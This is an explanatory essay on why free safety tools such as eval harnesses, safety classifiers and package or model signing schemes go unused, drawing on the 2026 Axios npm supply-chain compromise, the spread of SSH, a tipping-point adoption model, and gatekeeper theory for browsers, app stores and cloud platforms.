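# Why free safety tools go unused, and what browsers, app stores and cloud platforms change

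## Free safety tools and the companies between them and their users

A free safety tool is software, an AI model or a technical standard that its maker gives away to prevent or detect harm. Governments, AI companies and non-profits have made many of them. *awesome-safety-tools*, a list of open-source online safety tools kept by the non-profit ROOST, has more than a hundred entries, from software that recognises known abuse images to programs that attack AI models to find their weak points. Few people install these tools themselves. Most get them, if at all, through the company that makes their browser, runs their app store or hosts the AI model they are using. Many of the tools are praised and downloaded but go unused where they would matter, and people disagree about why.

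### The Axios attack

Axios is a free library that JavaScript programs use to send web requests. Programmers download it from npm, GitHub's public registry of JavaScript packages. It has over 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other packages depend on it, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026). On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of an Axios maintainer and published two versions containing malware. npm removed them about three hours later, but by then an automated job at OpenAI had downloaded and run one of them.

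That job signs OpenAI's Mac apps, so it had access to the certificate that identifies an app as OpenAI's. The company judged that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, but decided to revoke it anyway.

A free setting called minimumReleaseAge would have kept the bad version out, because it makes the installer ignore any version younger than a chosen age. Since npm usually removes malware within hours, waiting one day avoids most of it. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter on JavaScript development, credits the idea to pnpm, a free alternative to npm's own installer, and argues that OpenAI could have avoided the whole problem by using the setting. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) gives the root cause as a misconfigured job that had no minimumReleaseAge and pointed to outside code by a movable label instead of a fixed version.

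Signatures could also have caught the attack. npm's records linked the previous version, 1.14.0, to the project's automated build on GitHub, while the malicious 1.14.1 was published directly from the stolen account and had no such link. pnpm (2025) had already described a check, trustPolicy, that refuses a release whose evidence of origin is weaker than that of earlier releases. VentureBeat (2026) noted that npm had no equivalent. npm did have a command for verifying signatures, but *Package attestation*, Ledger's guide for developers, warns that the command works only after installation, when any script inside the package has already run. According to VentureBeat, the first infections came after 89 seconds, before a commercial scanner flagged the package at six minutes.

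By contrast, a Mac by default refuses to open an app unless Apple has checked it and issued a ticket for it, a process called notarisation. Once OpenAI had arranged to stop new notarisations under the old certificate, a thief could still have used that certificate to sign a fake ChatGPT, but Macs would have blocked the fake unless the user deliberately overrode the block. Mac users did not have to configure anything, but that is only part of the difference between notarisation and a waiting period. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes along with malware, and somebody has to grant the exceptions.

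Even a company that wants a safety tool can be attacked before it finishes rolling it out. After the Axios attack, OpenAI began introducing the waiting period across the company. In May 2026 a second poisoned library, from the TanStack project, reached two employees' devices that did not yet have the new settings, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Those employees had access to code repositories that held signing certificates, and OpenAI had to replace its certificates again.

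### Three kinds of tool, and who has to act

After a safety tool is released, up to four parties may have to act before it protects anyone: its maker, the company that installs it, the company that checks the result, and the company that shows the result to users. The number depends on the tool.

An eval harness is software that runs repeatable tests on an AI model and scores the answers. The best-known free one is probably Inspect, released in May 2024 by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), the package record for a September release, lists an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. A companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made tests. UK AISI reports in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* that Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, dropped its own framework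 after trying Inspect for three months, and that METR, another independent evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect.

The organisation that installs a harness does nearly all the work and gets most of the value, even if nobody else uses the same software. That work is substantial, because the institute says serious testing needs, among other things, a safe place to run untrusted code, controlled access to the models and a lot of computing power, and most teams build all this from scratch. A score protects people only once someone with the authority to fix, delay or restrict the model does so, and ordinary users need never see the score.

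A safety classifier, or guard model, checks whether a request or an answer breaks a given policy. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for example, has 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), takes text and images, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with the categories violated. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 after months of work with ROOST. It comes in two sizes and applies a policy that the developer writes, whereas older classifiers learn a fixed policy from labelled examples. Both gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian are under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Llama Guard 4 is under Meta's own Llama 4 licence. According to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, that licence withholds rights to multimodal Llama 4 models from people and companies based in the European Union. Llama Guard 4 is multimodal, so the exclusion probably covers it.

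To use a free safety classifier, the company that runs an AI model must put it in the path of every request, pay for the extra computation and decide what to do when it flags something. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) leaves it to developers to decide "how, if at all," to use the model's conclusions. In some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute. Smaller classifiers cost less to run, but *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) notes that even those with one to nine billion parameters need a graphics processor to answer quickly, and that they are hard to compare because their makers sort harms into different categories.

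François, Péran and colleagues (2025) add in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that some developers have more work to do than others. Most closed models sold over the internet include some built-in filters, but a developer who starts from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, has to choose among duplicate tools that often don't work together. They also think that where regulation is missing or unsettled, fear for one's reputation is often the main reason to use safety tools.

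A signing scheme attaches a cryptographic signature that shows who issued something and that nobody has altered it since. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) announced signed statements that link an npm package to the source code and build it came from. For AI models, OpenSSF Model Signing is a free specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, the signing project Sigstore and Google's open-source security team. Content Credentials are signed metadata about how a picture, video or sound file was made, under the C2PA standard.

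Signatures depend the most on other people. The publisher has to sign, the site that carries the file has to keep the signature, a program has to check it, and for a photograph, a platform has to show the viewer the result. If nobody checks, signing is wasted effort, and if hardly anybody signs, a check that rejects unsigned files rejects nearly everything. This is a bootstrapping problem, in which nobody adopts first because the tool is worth the effort only once others use it. *Adventures in Nodeland* argues that even a valid signed record of origin is worse than useless when an attacker has fully taken over a maintainer's identity, because it makes a malicious package look credible.

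### Distribution chokepoints

A distribution chokepoint is an intermediary that many users or producers must pass through. Integration is when such a company builds a tool into its own product. Seven kinds of intermediary matter most for safety tools.

| Chokepoint | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Browser | Which websites open normally and which open behind a warning |
| App store | Which apps people can install, and what a developer must do first; the maker of the operating system often has the same power |
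| Cloud platform | Which tools business customers find in the catalogue, and the settings a new system starts with |
| Inference provider (a company that runs AI models on its own machines and sells access) | What happens to a request before the model gets it, and to an answer before the user does |
| Model hub | What a publisher must attach to a model, and what a downloader learns about its origin |
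| Social platform | Whether information attached to a picture survives the upload, and whether viewers see it |
| Package registry | Who may publish under a package's name, and often what the installer does by default |

Inference providers can filter a great deal of AI traffic, but anyone with a decent computer can bypass them by running an open-weight model at home with a free program such as Ollama. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security firm SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 Ollama installations reachable from the open internet in 130 countries, a little over 30% of them in China (The Hacker News, 2026). Nearly half could call outside tools as well as produce text. The big platforms' safeguards don't cover these machines.

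### Four levels of uptake

Integration can be half-hearted or total, and four levels capture most of the range:

- Available: anyone can get the tool, and the intermediary does nothing with it.
- Offered as an option: the intermediary has built the tool in, and each customer has to switch it on.
- On by default: the tool runs unless someone switches it off.
- Required: nobody can use the service, or some part of it, without the tool.

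Most free classifiers are at the lower end. Microsoft's cloud catalogue lists gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and OpenRouter's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page offers Meta's classifier as one of the many models the company sells access to. In both places, customers have to know that a classifier is worth having and then connect it.

Package installers have been making protections the default and, in one case, a requirement. An earlier version of pnpm offered the waiting period as an option. In pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*, a one-day wait is on by default, but users still have to turn on trustPolicy, the check that would have refused the bad Axios release. npm changed its defaults later. In March 2026, *npm's defaults are bad* criticized npm for letting every package run its own scripts during installation, although very few need to, and noted that the Axios attacker had used this. GitHub's *Upcoming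 breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced in June that these scripts would no longer run without explicit permission, and version 12 came out in July. The Hacker News (2026) reported that npm also stopped access tokens that skip two-factor authentication from performing sensitive account actions, which makes two-factor authentication a requirement for those actions.

The same measure can be at different levels for different parties. Notarisation is a default for Mac users, who can override it, but developers who want ordinary customers have little choice but to notarise their software.

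### Counting adoption

Adoption means actual use in live systems, which the numbers that makers like to quote mostly don't measure. In May 2026 a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free tool, reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, the large model hub, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. It contained data-stealing malware, and investigators suspected that someone had inflated the counts, according to The Hacker News (2026). Genuine counts also mislead, because an automated build may fetch the same package every time it runs, and a single download of a classifier may screen a million conversations or never be used. A star on a code-sharing site shows only that someone liked the look of a project. Membership of a standards body is even weaker evidence of adoption, since a company can join without changing any product.

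Useful measures of adoption give a share of a total, such as the proportion of web pages that load over an encrypted connection, or the proportion of a model's running copies that have a classifier in front of them. Where no one can count everything, an auditor can check a sample. *I audited the top 50 npm packages* did this in April 2026 and found signed records of origin on six of the fifty most-downloaded packages, three years after npm introduced such records. Two of the six share a release pipeline, so the audit counts five independent publishers. This was one developer's check, but anyone can repeat it, and *Are we attested yet?* tracks the top 500 in the same way. Both count signed packages, but neither shows how many people verify what they install.

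*On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 commits, which are recorded changes to code, and found valid signatures on 33%. But GitHub automatically signs changes that people make through its website. Excluding those commits and the work of bots left 399,520, of which only 9.65% had a valid signature. Roughly 87% of the signed commits therefore came from the website or from bots. The 33% figure shows how much code on GitHub is signed, but 9.65% is a better guide to how many developers will take the trouble to sign their own work.

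### Four explanations

There are four competing views on why some of these tools catch on and others don't. The first is that a good free tool spreads by itself, because people adopt what works once it is cheap and easy enough. The second is that adoption depends on a company that users already have to go through. On this view, a tool that is useful only when others use it will stall before it has enough users to make adoption worthwhile for the next one, unless such a company builds it in. The third is that adoption depends on law and contracts, because companies seldom integrate safety tools until a regulator or a large customer requires them to. The fourth is that browsers, app stores and cloud platforms may well be able to decide which tools get adopted but should not have this power, because a company that can impose a safety tool on everyone can impose self-serving rules in the same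 way.

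## The view that a good free tool spreads by itself

People who hold this view think many unused safety tools deserve to go unused because they are hard to install, badly explained, or solve a slightly different problem from the developer's. They think the surest way to improve a tool is to publish its code, so that outsiders can find and fix faults and adapt it to jobs its maker never thought of. Once the tool is worth installing, they argue, people will install it without a browser or cloud company pushing them to.

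### The argument from openness

François and colleagues argue this at length for AI safety. Their report came out of a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University hosted in San Francisco in November 2024. A year earlier, the two institutions had coordinated an open letter, eventually with more than 1,800 signatures, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety.

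François and colleagues argue that independent researchers can check how an open tool works, that communities its maker overlooked can adapt it, and that developers who control it themselves don't face unexpected changes by a supplier. They also borrow an argument from computer security, where, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, most specialists think that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who would often get the tools anyway.

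François and colleagues blame much of the slow uptake on the state of the tools. Most methods for training models to resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) are "more research artifacts than mature out of the box tools." Safety datasets sort harms into different categories, so anyone who wants to combine two of them may have to pay for relabelling. Developers can't find basic guidance on how to filter content. The paper also cites research which found that even in the OECD's catalogue for trustworthy AI, many tools rely on faulty or discredited measures. François and colleagues expect regulation, as well as quality, to drive adoption, and they call lower barriers "another powerful lever."

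Several organisations have acted on this thinking. ROOST, which Columbia and Mozilla launched after the meeting, builds and maintains shared components, such as software for matching known abuse images, so that platforms don't each have to write their own. When UK AISI released Inspect, its chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped that others would "adapt and build upon the open source platform" (UKAuthority, *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*). OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) adds that people are more likely to trust Inspect because independent researchers can review the code.

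### How SSH replaced telnet

The best historical case for the view is SSH, or "secure shell", a program for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Before SSH, people used telnet, or the Unix commands rlogin, rsh and rcp. Telnet sent passwords unencrypted, so anyone listening in on the network could collect them.

Tatu Ylönen wrote SSH after a password-sniffing attack at his university. Rosasco and Larochelle (2003) trace its spread in *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets*. Ylönen released the program in July 1995. By the end of the year it had around 20,000 users and he was getting 150 emails a day asking for help, so he founded a company to sell the software and handle the email. The company's licences became more and more restrictive, and in 1999 developers from OpenBSD, a free operating system, turned an early version with a liberal licence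 into OpenSSH. By the end of 2000 SSH had an estimated two million users. It spread without help from Microsoft, which kept shipping a telnet program with Windows but no SSH program.

Rosasco and Larochelle attribute SSH's success mainly to ease of use and equal functionality. SSH was a drop-in replacement that did everything the old commands did, and users who knew rlogin already knew more or less how to use it. It also automatically displayed graphical programs from a remote machine on the user's own screen, which had previously required adjusting settings in every session. Because the protocol was open, more than a dozen compatible client programs appeared, many of them free, so an organisation that switched did not have to depend on one supplier.

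An SSH client is useless without servers that support it, and the reverse. But most people logged in to only a few machines, and many to just one, so they needed only those machines to run SSH. The number of SSH servers elsewhere hardly mattered to them. An organisation that moved its own staff and servers to SSH got the full benefit almost immediately. Ozment and Schechter (2006) call this subnetwork adoption in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, and compare it to the fax machine, which companies first bought to connect their own offices.

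Server administrators also had both a motive to switch to SSH and the power to make others switch. On a shared Unix machine, an attacker with one stolen password could often take over the whole system, and the administrator then had to clean up. Administrators could require SSH within their organisation and tell everyone which servers had switched. So SSH spread partly because the people who had to deal with break-ins required others to use it.

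In *Re: ssh - are you nuts?!?* (2000), a message to a NetBSD mailing list, the writer preferred IPsec in principle because it protects all traffic, not only logins. But IPsec needed certificates and a body to issue them, and a secure version of telnet needed a dedicated machine that was painful to set up. The writer used SSH instead because it did most of the job "with much less pain."

Secure file transfer is an even better comparison, because some of the tools came in the same free, open-source packages as SSH and still did badly. In 2003 most people still moved files with FTP, which also exposed passwords. The alternatives were scp, which lacked many of FTP's features, sftp, which did not work with existing FTP software, and commercial products that were often incompatible with both. Few of the graphical programs that ordinary users wanted supported scp or sftp, and none of the options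 offered a new convenience to make switching worthwhile. Rosasco and Larochelle also point out that many people had an FTP account on a machine they were not allowed to log in to. A thief who stole such a password could often harm only its owner, so the administrator had much less reason to force a change.

### Three complaints about the SSH story

SSH had some help from intermediaries, in this case the makers of operating systems, who decide what users find already installed. OpenSSH came with OpenBSD from December 1999, and all the major versions of Linux soon included it, according to Geerling's *A brief history of SSH and remote access*. The figure of two million users dates from a year after OpenBSD began including OpenSSH, so some of the growth may well be due to bundling. But the bundlers were following demand that already existed. SSH had its first 20,000 users within six months,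 with no bundling, and Theo de Raadt, who founded both OpenBSD and OpenSSH, said that in the two years before OpenSSH came out, the first thing many people did after installing OpenBSD was to add SSH.

A free tool can also be expensive to adopt. In a 2004 exchange on a mailing list for network operators, which Lewinski (2004) quotes in *Re: IT security people sleep well*, Crist Clark complained that moving off telnet meant converting scripts and retraining staff and users, which could be very expensive or infeasible. Some older equipment couldn't switch at all because its manufacturer had never released a version that supported SSH, so the owner depended on the manufacturer to act.

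People may also have adopted SSH without caring much about security. A reader with the username dlang (2011), commenting on *Laurie: Improving SSL certificate security*, thought that SSH spread because it was convenient to log in, copy files and tunnel other traffic through one connection. Liston (2013) argued in *Is SSH no more secure than telnet?* that SSH in its default and most common set-up is no more secure than telnet. That is too strong if the threat is someone reading passwords off the network, which SSH does prevent. But even there, an attacker who intercepts a client's first connection to a server can impersonate the server, because that is when the client learns to recognise it. A tool that spreads because it is convenient will reach many people who never configure it with care.

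### Who uses eval harnesses

An eval harness resembles SSH in the way that matters most, because whoever runs it benefits at once, without waiting for anyone else.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, publishes lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used free tool that runs language models through many standard tests. Hundreds of papers have used it, according to a review by Spisak, Greco and colleagues for the AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and non-profits. Dozens of organisations use it internally, including NVIDIA, Cohere and the research collaboration BigScience. It also produced the scores for the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models.

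Inspect is newer and more closely related to safety. UK AISI counts more than 240 contributors to Inspect's code and says that other government institutions have adopted the tool for their own tests. Some people have built new tools on it, as the argument from openness would predict. *EvalSense* (2026), for example, builds on Inspect to help users choose an evaluation method for a specialised field and check that the method works.

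Apollo Research's decision to replace its own harness with Inspect, announced on 13 November 2024, is a good test of the view because the old harness suited its needs. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists several drawbacks. Moving existing tests might take weeks and would bring new bugs, Apollo would lose control over the design, and it might have to wait longer for features it wanted. But its trial of Inspect went well. The software already had things Apollo lacked, and Inspect's developers often answered difficult questions within hours and added many requested features by the next morning. Converting tests into partners' formats had been painful, so Apollo also hoped that everyone would settle on Inspect, but it expected the switch to be worthwhile even if they didn't.

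That kind of service costs money. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe eight months of maintaining Inspect's companion collection of tests, which then had more than 70. Volunteers did much of the work of adding tests, in five-week groups of five to ten engineers, each group with a project manager. The results for a new test had to come within 5% of the published ones. They often didn't, because the original researchers had left out details such as the exact settings, and somebody had to track down the cause. To save money, contributors often checked only a sample, spending at most $100 or using 10–20% of the data. UK AISI paid for development and maintenance, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of volunteers. Abbas and colleagues concluded that this sort of infrastructure needs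 sustained funding. Some funding has evidently continued, since the collection has roughly tripled in size and the UK AI Security Institute released *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) in late November.

Lists of users and contributors are good evidence that serious evaluators chose these harnesses, but they don't show what proportion of AI developers run any harness before releasing a model.

### Did harnesses have chokepoints too?

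Someone who thinks adoption needs a powerful intermediary could reply that harnesses had several. Hugging Face's leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, so anyone who wanted a high rank had a reason to run it first. A government backed Inspect.

The leaderboard surely helped, but it doesn't explain everything, because BigScience released its main model in 2022 and the leaderboard only appeared in 2023. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathers more than 200,000 published test results, covering 22,235 models, into one database. About 12% came from Hugging Face, and nearly all of these are probably from the leaderboard, because the total of 27,444 is exactly six times 4,574, and the database has 4,574 results each for several of the six tests the leaderboard used. Another 71% came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. The database over-represents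 whatever was easy to collect and is a poor guide to which harness produced a given score, but it does suggest that most published testing happens away from the hub.

UK AISI is also not a chokepoint the way a browser is. Evaluators can use EleutherAI's harness or Stanford University's HELM instead of Inspect and lose only features. The institute provided a subsidy, meaning it paid to lower the cost for everybody, which Ozment and Schechter list as a separate way to get a technology adopted. The institute might have a little more influence over evaluators who want to work with it, given Apollo's trouble with its partners' formats.

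The reply is strongest when it comes to comparing results. Meta's LLaMA 65B model has two published scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference came from the harness. A developer can learn a lot about a model from either score, but can't tell whether it beats a competitor's model unless both were tested the same way. A leaderboard solves this by running every test itself. Without one, people have to record how they ran their tests, and they mostly don't. In 98% of the results that Batzner and colleagues collected, the record does not show which service ran the model, although this can change the score. They also found 31 different reporting formats. They propose a common format, but admit that its value depends on many others adopting it. So harnesses have spread without much help, but the habit of reporting results in a reusable form, which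 mainly benefits other people, has not.

### What developers say is missing

In 2024, Spisak and colleagues surveyed AI Alliance members about their safety practices and got 110 responses, about half from large companies. On average, respondents rated their concern about safety in their applications at about 8 out of 10. They did not trust the existing benchmarks. Their top request was better safety evaluations, followed by automated red-teaming (software that attacks a model to find its weaknesses) and better guardrails.

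Free tools of all three kinds already existed, and the same review lists dozens, so the respondents seem to have wanted better tools more than additional ones. That fits the view, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The respondents belonged to an association whose safety work Meta and IBM lead, and both companies make free safety tools. Also, people who have never got round to installing a tool will often say it isn't good enough, because they don't want to admit that they didn't install it because nobody required them to.

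Complaints from users are more specific. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected bug reports, feature requests and questions from the GitHub pages of 57 harnesses. It used an AI model, checked against human judgements, to sort the 16,560 that concerned running evaluations. About 24% were about missing features, 20% about poor documentation and 17% about software that failed to catch invalid input or other errors. Only 8% concerned wrong results, such as faulty scoring. Connecting the harness to the models, datasets and automated judges it needed was the stage that drew the most complaints, at 41%.

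Some of the gaps matter for safety. Only 13 of the 57 harnesses could estimate how uncertain a score was, and only five could raise an alert when a model got worse between runs. Four could test a model on a sample of real user traffic, so most measure how a model does on prepared tests, not how it behaves with the public.

These complaints don't explain why anyone stayed away, since nearly all come from people who were already trying to use the software. If anything, they count against the idea that quality matters most, because developers put up with missing features and bad manuals to get the scores they needed.

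### When the view holds

A good free tool is most likely to spread by itself when the person who installs it benefits immediately and needs nobody else to act. SSH met these conditions inside a single organisation, except on equipment whose manufacturer had to add support and never did. Administrators kept using telnet on that equipment. Secure file transfer offered administrators themselves too little benefit. Harnesses meet the conditions when a team is testing its own model, but not when it wants to compare its scores with everyone else's.

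Even a tool that meets all three conditions can go unused. A waiting period for new packages protects whoever turns it on, whether or not anyone else does, yet OpenAI's signing job didn't have one at the time of the Axios attack. A waiting period helps only when there is an attack, whereas SSH made logging in to a remote machine easier every day. To spread by itself, a tool probably has to give the people who install it a benefit they notice in ordinary use.

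## The view that adoption needs an intermediary with reach

SSH spread without an intermediary because an organisation got the full benefit of it without waiting for anyone else. Many safety tools give their users almost no benefit until other people install them too. People who think adoption depends on intermediaries say these tools will stay unused, however good they are, unless a company with many users builds them into its product.

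### Why nobody goes first

Ozment and Schechter give the clearest model of the problem. In it, people already use a network, such as email, that a security technology would improve. Adopting the technology has a fixed cost, *c*, for each user and brings a benefit, *b(A)*, where *A* is the set of adopters. The benefit can differ from user to user, but they assume it never shrinks when more people adopt.

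In any group of adopters, the people whose benefit at least covers their cost are winners, and the rest are losers. Society can still benefit when losers adopt, because each of them may raise everyone else's benefit. The winners could in principle pay the losers to join, but the winners' gains are usually spread thinly over so many people that nobody can collect the money. A government could order the losers to adopt, but would then have to cover their costs or face their resistance.

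Suppose people can adopt a tool instantly and lose nothing by waiting. A sensible user then waits until the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Adoption spreads only if people can join one after another, each gaining at the moment of joining. Often the first person to join would gain nothing, so nobody starts, even though everybody might be better off if they all adopted together.

To put numbers on this, Ozment and Schechter make two simplifications. All users get the same benefit, and it depends only on the share of users who have adopted, *x*. They then need a formula for how the benefit grows. Under Metcalfe's law, every new member of a network adds the same value for each existing member. Odlyzko and Tilly argued instead that later members add less than early ones, so the value to each member grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Ozment and Schechter use this second idea:

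*B(x)* = ln(1 + *Qx*), where *Q* = *e*^*M* − 1

Here *M* is the greatest benefit a user can get, and *Q* is set so that the benefit equals *M* once everyone has adopted.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let *M* be 2 and the cost 1, which makes *Q* about 6.39. If everyone adopts the tool, each person gets a benefit of 2 for a cost of 1. When only 10% of users have adopted it, the benefit is 0.49. The benefit equals the cost when 1 + 6.39*x* equals *e*, which happens at about 27% of users. Below this tipping point nobody has a reason to adopt the tool, and above it everybody does. Halving the cost lowers the tipping point to about 10%.

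Now suppose that a browser company with 30% of users switches the tool on for all its customers. The benefit to each rises to 1.07, which exceeds the cost of 1, so the other 70% have a reason to adopt it too. A company with 20% of users would raise the benefit to only 0.82, leaving each of its customers 0.18 worse off, and nobody else would adopt the tool. But 20% would be enough if the cost were halved, so lowering a tool's cost also reduces the reach that an intermediary needs.

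The exact figures depend on the shape of the benefit curve, which nobody has measured for most safety tools. Under Metcalfe's law, the benefit in this example would rise in a straight line, the tipping point would be 50%, and the browser with 30% of users would fall short. The model is much better at showing how a company with reach could matter than at predicting how much reach it needs.

The example understates one advantage of intermediaries, because it puts the full burden of adoption on every user. When a tool arrives in a software update, adopting it takes users almost no effort, and the company does the engineering once. Ozment and Schechter make a similar point about companies that run parts of the internet's address system for their customers: once such a company has added a security feature, each extra customer costs it little.

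### Why signatures are harder

Ozment and Schechter use an email example to explain a further problem with signing schemes. Bob has adopted signatures and receives an unsigned message that seems to come from Alice. If Alice signs all her email, the message is a forgery, but if she doesn't use signatures, it may well be real. Bob can't tell which without knowing whether Alice has adopted the scheme. If he accepts unsigned email, a forger only has to leave off the signature, so Bob has gained very little by adopting. If he rejects it, he can't get email from anyone who hasn't adopted.

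Refusing unsigned messages cuts a user off from the most people when few people sign. In the same illustration, suppose that refusing adds a loss of 2(1 − *x*), which falls to zero as everyone adopts signing.

| Share of users who have adopted | Benefit to each | Cost of an ordinary tool | Cost if the user also refuses unsigned messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 1 | 2.80 |
| 30% | 1.07 | 1 | 2.40 |
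| 50% | 1.43 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 67% | 1.66 | 1 | 1.66 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

The tipping point rises from about 27% to about 67%, so the browser with 30% of users is now far below it. A similar drawback exists on npm, where a developer who insisted on signed records of origin in April 2026 would have had to do without 44 of the 50 most-downloaded packages.

If Bob could reliably learn who signs, he could avoid the extra burden. He could reject unsigned messages in Alice's name and still accept them from people who never sign, and the tipping point would fall back to 27%. pnpm's trustPolicy works roughly like this, because it compares each package only with its own earlier releases. Ozment and Schechter hoped that DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address system, would let anyone look up who had adopted a given scheme.

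A company that controls both the senders and the receivers can also make all the senders sign before it switches on the check. Apple has this power over the developers of Mac apps. A browser maker doesn't have that power over every website, and the maker of an email program has even less over everyone who sends email.

### Six ways past the tipping point

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get a technology past its tipping point. An intermediary that controls distribution, such as a browser or an app store, can use most of them on its own.

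| Remedy | How it works | Can one chokepoint do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | Everyone must adopt or pay a penalty | Only for its own customers |
| Partial mandate | Enough people must adopt to reach the tipping point, and the rest follow | Yes, if it has enough users |
| Bundling | The tool comes with something else that people want | Yes, by building it into its own product |
| Subnetwork adoption | A group that gets most of the benefit internally adopts first | Yes, if both sides are its customers |
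| Coordination | Several groups agree to adopt together | No, though it can organise the agreement |
| Subsidy | Somebody lowers the cost of adopting | Yes |

The best argument for this view is probably that non-profits and governments have limited reach. A non-profit such as ROOST can subsidise a tool and bring adopters together, but it has no customers to impose it on and no popular product to bundle it into. A government can mandate a tool, but only within its own borders.

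In the model, a mandate gives people who adopt an added benefit, which is avoiding the penalty. If the first adopter would otherwise gain nothing, the penalty has to be larger than the whole cost of adopting. An app store can easily impose a penalty that large by refusing to carry the app. A setting that is on by default is a milder, partial mandate, because users can turn it off. A cloud company that merely offers a tool as an option provides a small subsidy by making it easier to install, but each customer still has to decide whether to adopt it, and will usually decline if nobody else is using it.

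Adoption can also stall when a mandate covers only some sites. Card networks required online merchants to adopt HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, but Ozment and Schechter found in 2006 that most other sites had not followed. Someone also has to recruit the partners, draft the agreement and perhaps enforce it, though this coordination should be easier among a handful of browser makers than among millions of websites.

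### When an intermediary can act

Legal scholars asked when to rely on intermediaries long before the question was raised about safety tools. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined what he called gatekeeper liability, which holds private parties responsible if they could have disrupted someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate but did not. He focused mostly on lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud.

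Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the theory to the internet. He quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing this kind of duty:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter it.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has.
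- Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the trouble that gatekeeping causes innocent customers.

The third condition, about alternatives, is a serious problem for some safety tools. Zittrain saw this problem in file sharing. He thought the US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against Grokster, a company that distributed a file-sharing program, had no practical effect on how people got and used such programs. The newest ones often had no central website or service to shut down. Similarly, an inference provider can do nothing about someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

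Zittrain also explains three roles that Kraakman gave to gatekeepers. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail a simple test. A chaperone has a deep, continuing relationship with clients and can make complicated judgements about their conduct. Checking a signature or the age of a package is a bouncer's job, because a program can easily get a yes-or-no answer. Running a safety classifier is closer to a chaperone's job, because somebody has to write the policy, settle doubtful cases and answer customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Zittrain thought that online services would find a chaperone's duties hard even for defamation, since they would need some idea of whether each post was true. If the difficulty of detection matters as much as Kraakman believed, intermediaries should be more willing to integrate signature checks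 than classifiers.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, extend the idea to compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power for AI. They propose four roles:

- Securers protect AI models and customers' data from theft.
- Record keepers store information about who uses how much computing power.
- Verifiers check customers' identities and some facts about what they are running.
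- Enforcers limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

Governments already give other companies duties like these. Banks must verify customers' identities and keep records, and airlines must check passengers and sometimes refuse to let them board.

Heim and colleagues give good reasons to think compute providers could do the same. Training or widely deploying the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. These chips are easy to detect and count, and their owner can refuse a customer access to them. One provider often serves several AI companies, and far fewer companies can supply computing power on this scale than there are banks. Using only billing records and basic technical data, a provider could probably tell whether a customer was training a large model or running one, and measure how much computing power the customer used.

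However, Heim and colleagues also found that a provider cannot check whether a customer ran a particular evaluation, or what data it used for training, without access to the customer's code and data. So a cloud company could refuse to serve a developer without a certificate of testing, but it couldn't confirm for itself that the developer had run Inspect. They hope further research on confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is processing it, will eventually let customers prove such things without revealing their secrets.

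Their proposal doesn't cover companies that sell access to ready-made models, although they say the same roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. These companies matter more for safety classifiers than companies that rent out chips, because they handle each request and answer.

The proposal has two further difficulties. Some leading AI companies own their data centres, so under the rules Heim and colleagues propose, they would be checking themselves. AI developers might also move to countries with looser rules, so the scheme needs international agreement.

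### When it wants to

In the terms of Ozment and Schechter's model, an intermediary adopts a tool when its own benefits exceed its own costs. It may gain more than any single user because it can benefit from the safety of all its users. A computer maker, for example, has a better product to sell if its customers get fewer viruses. But many safety tools protect people who are not the intermediary's customers.

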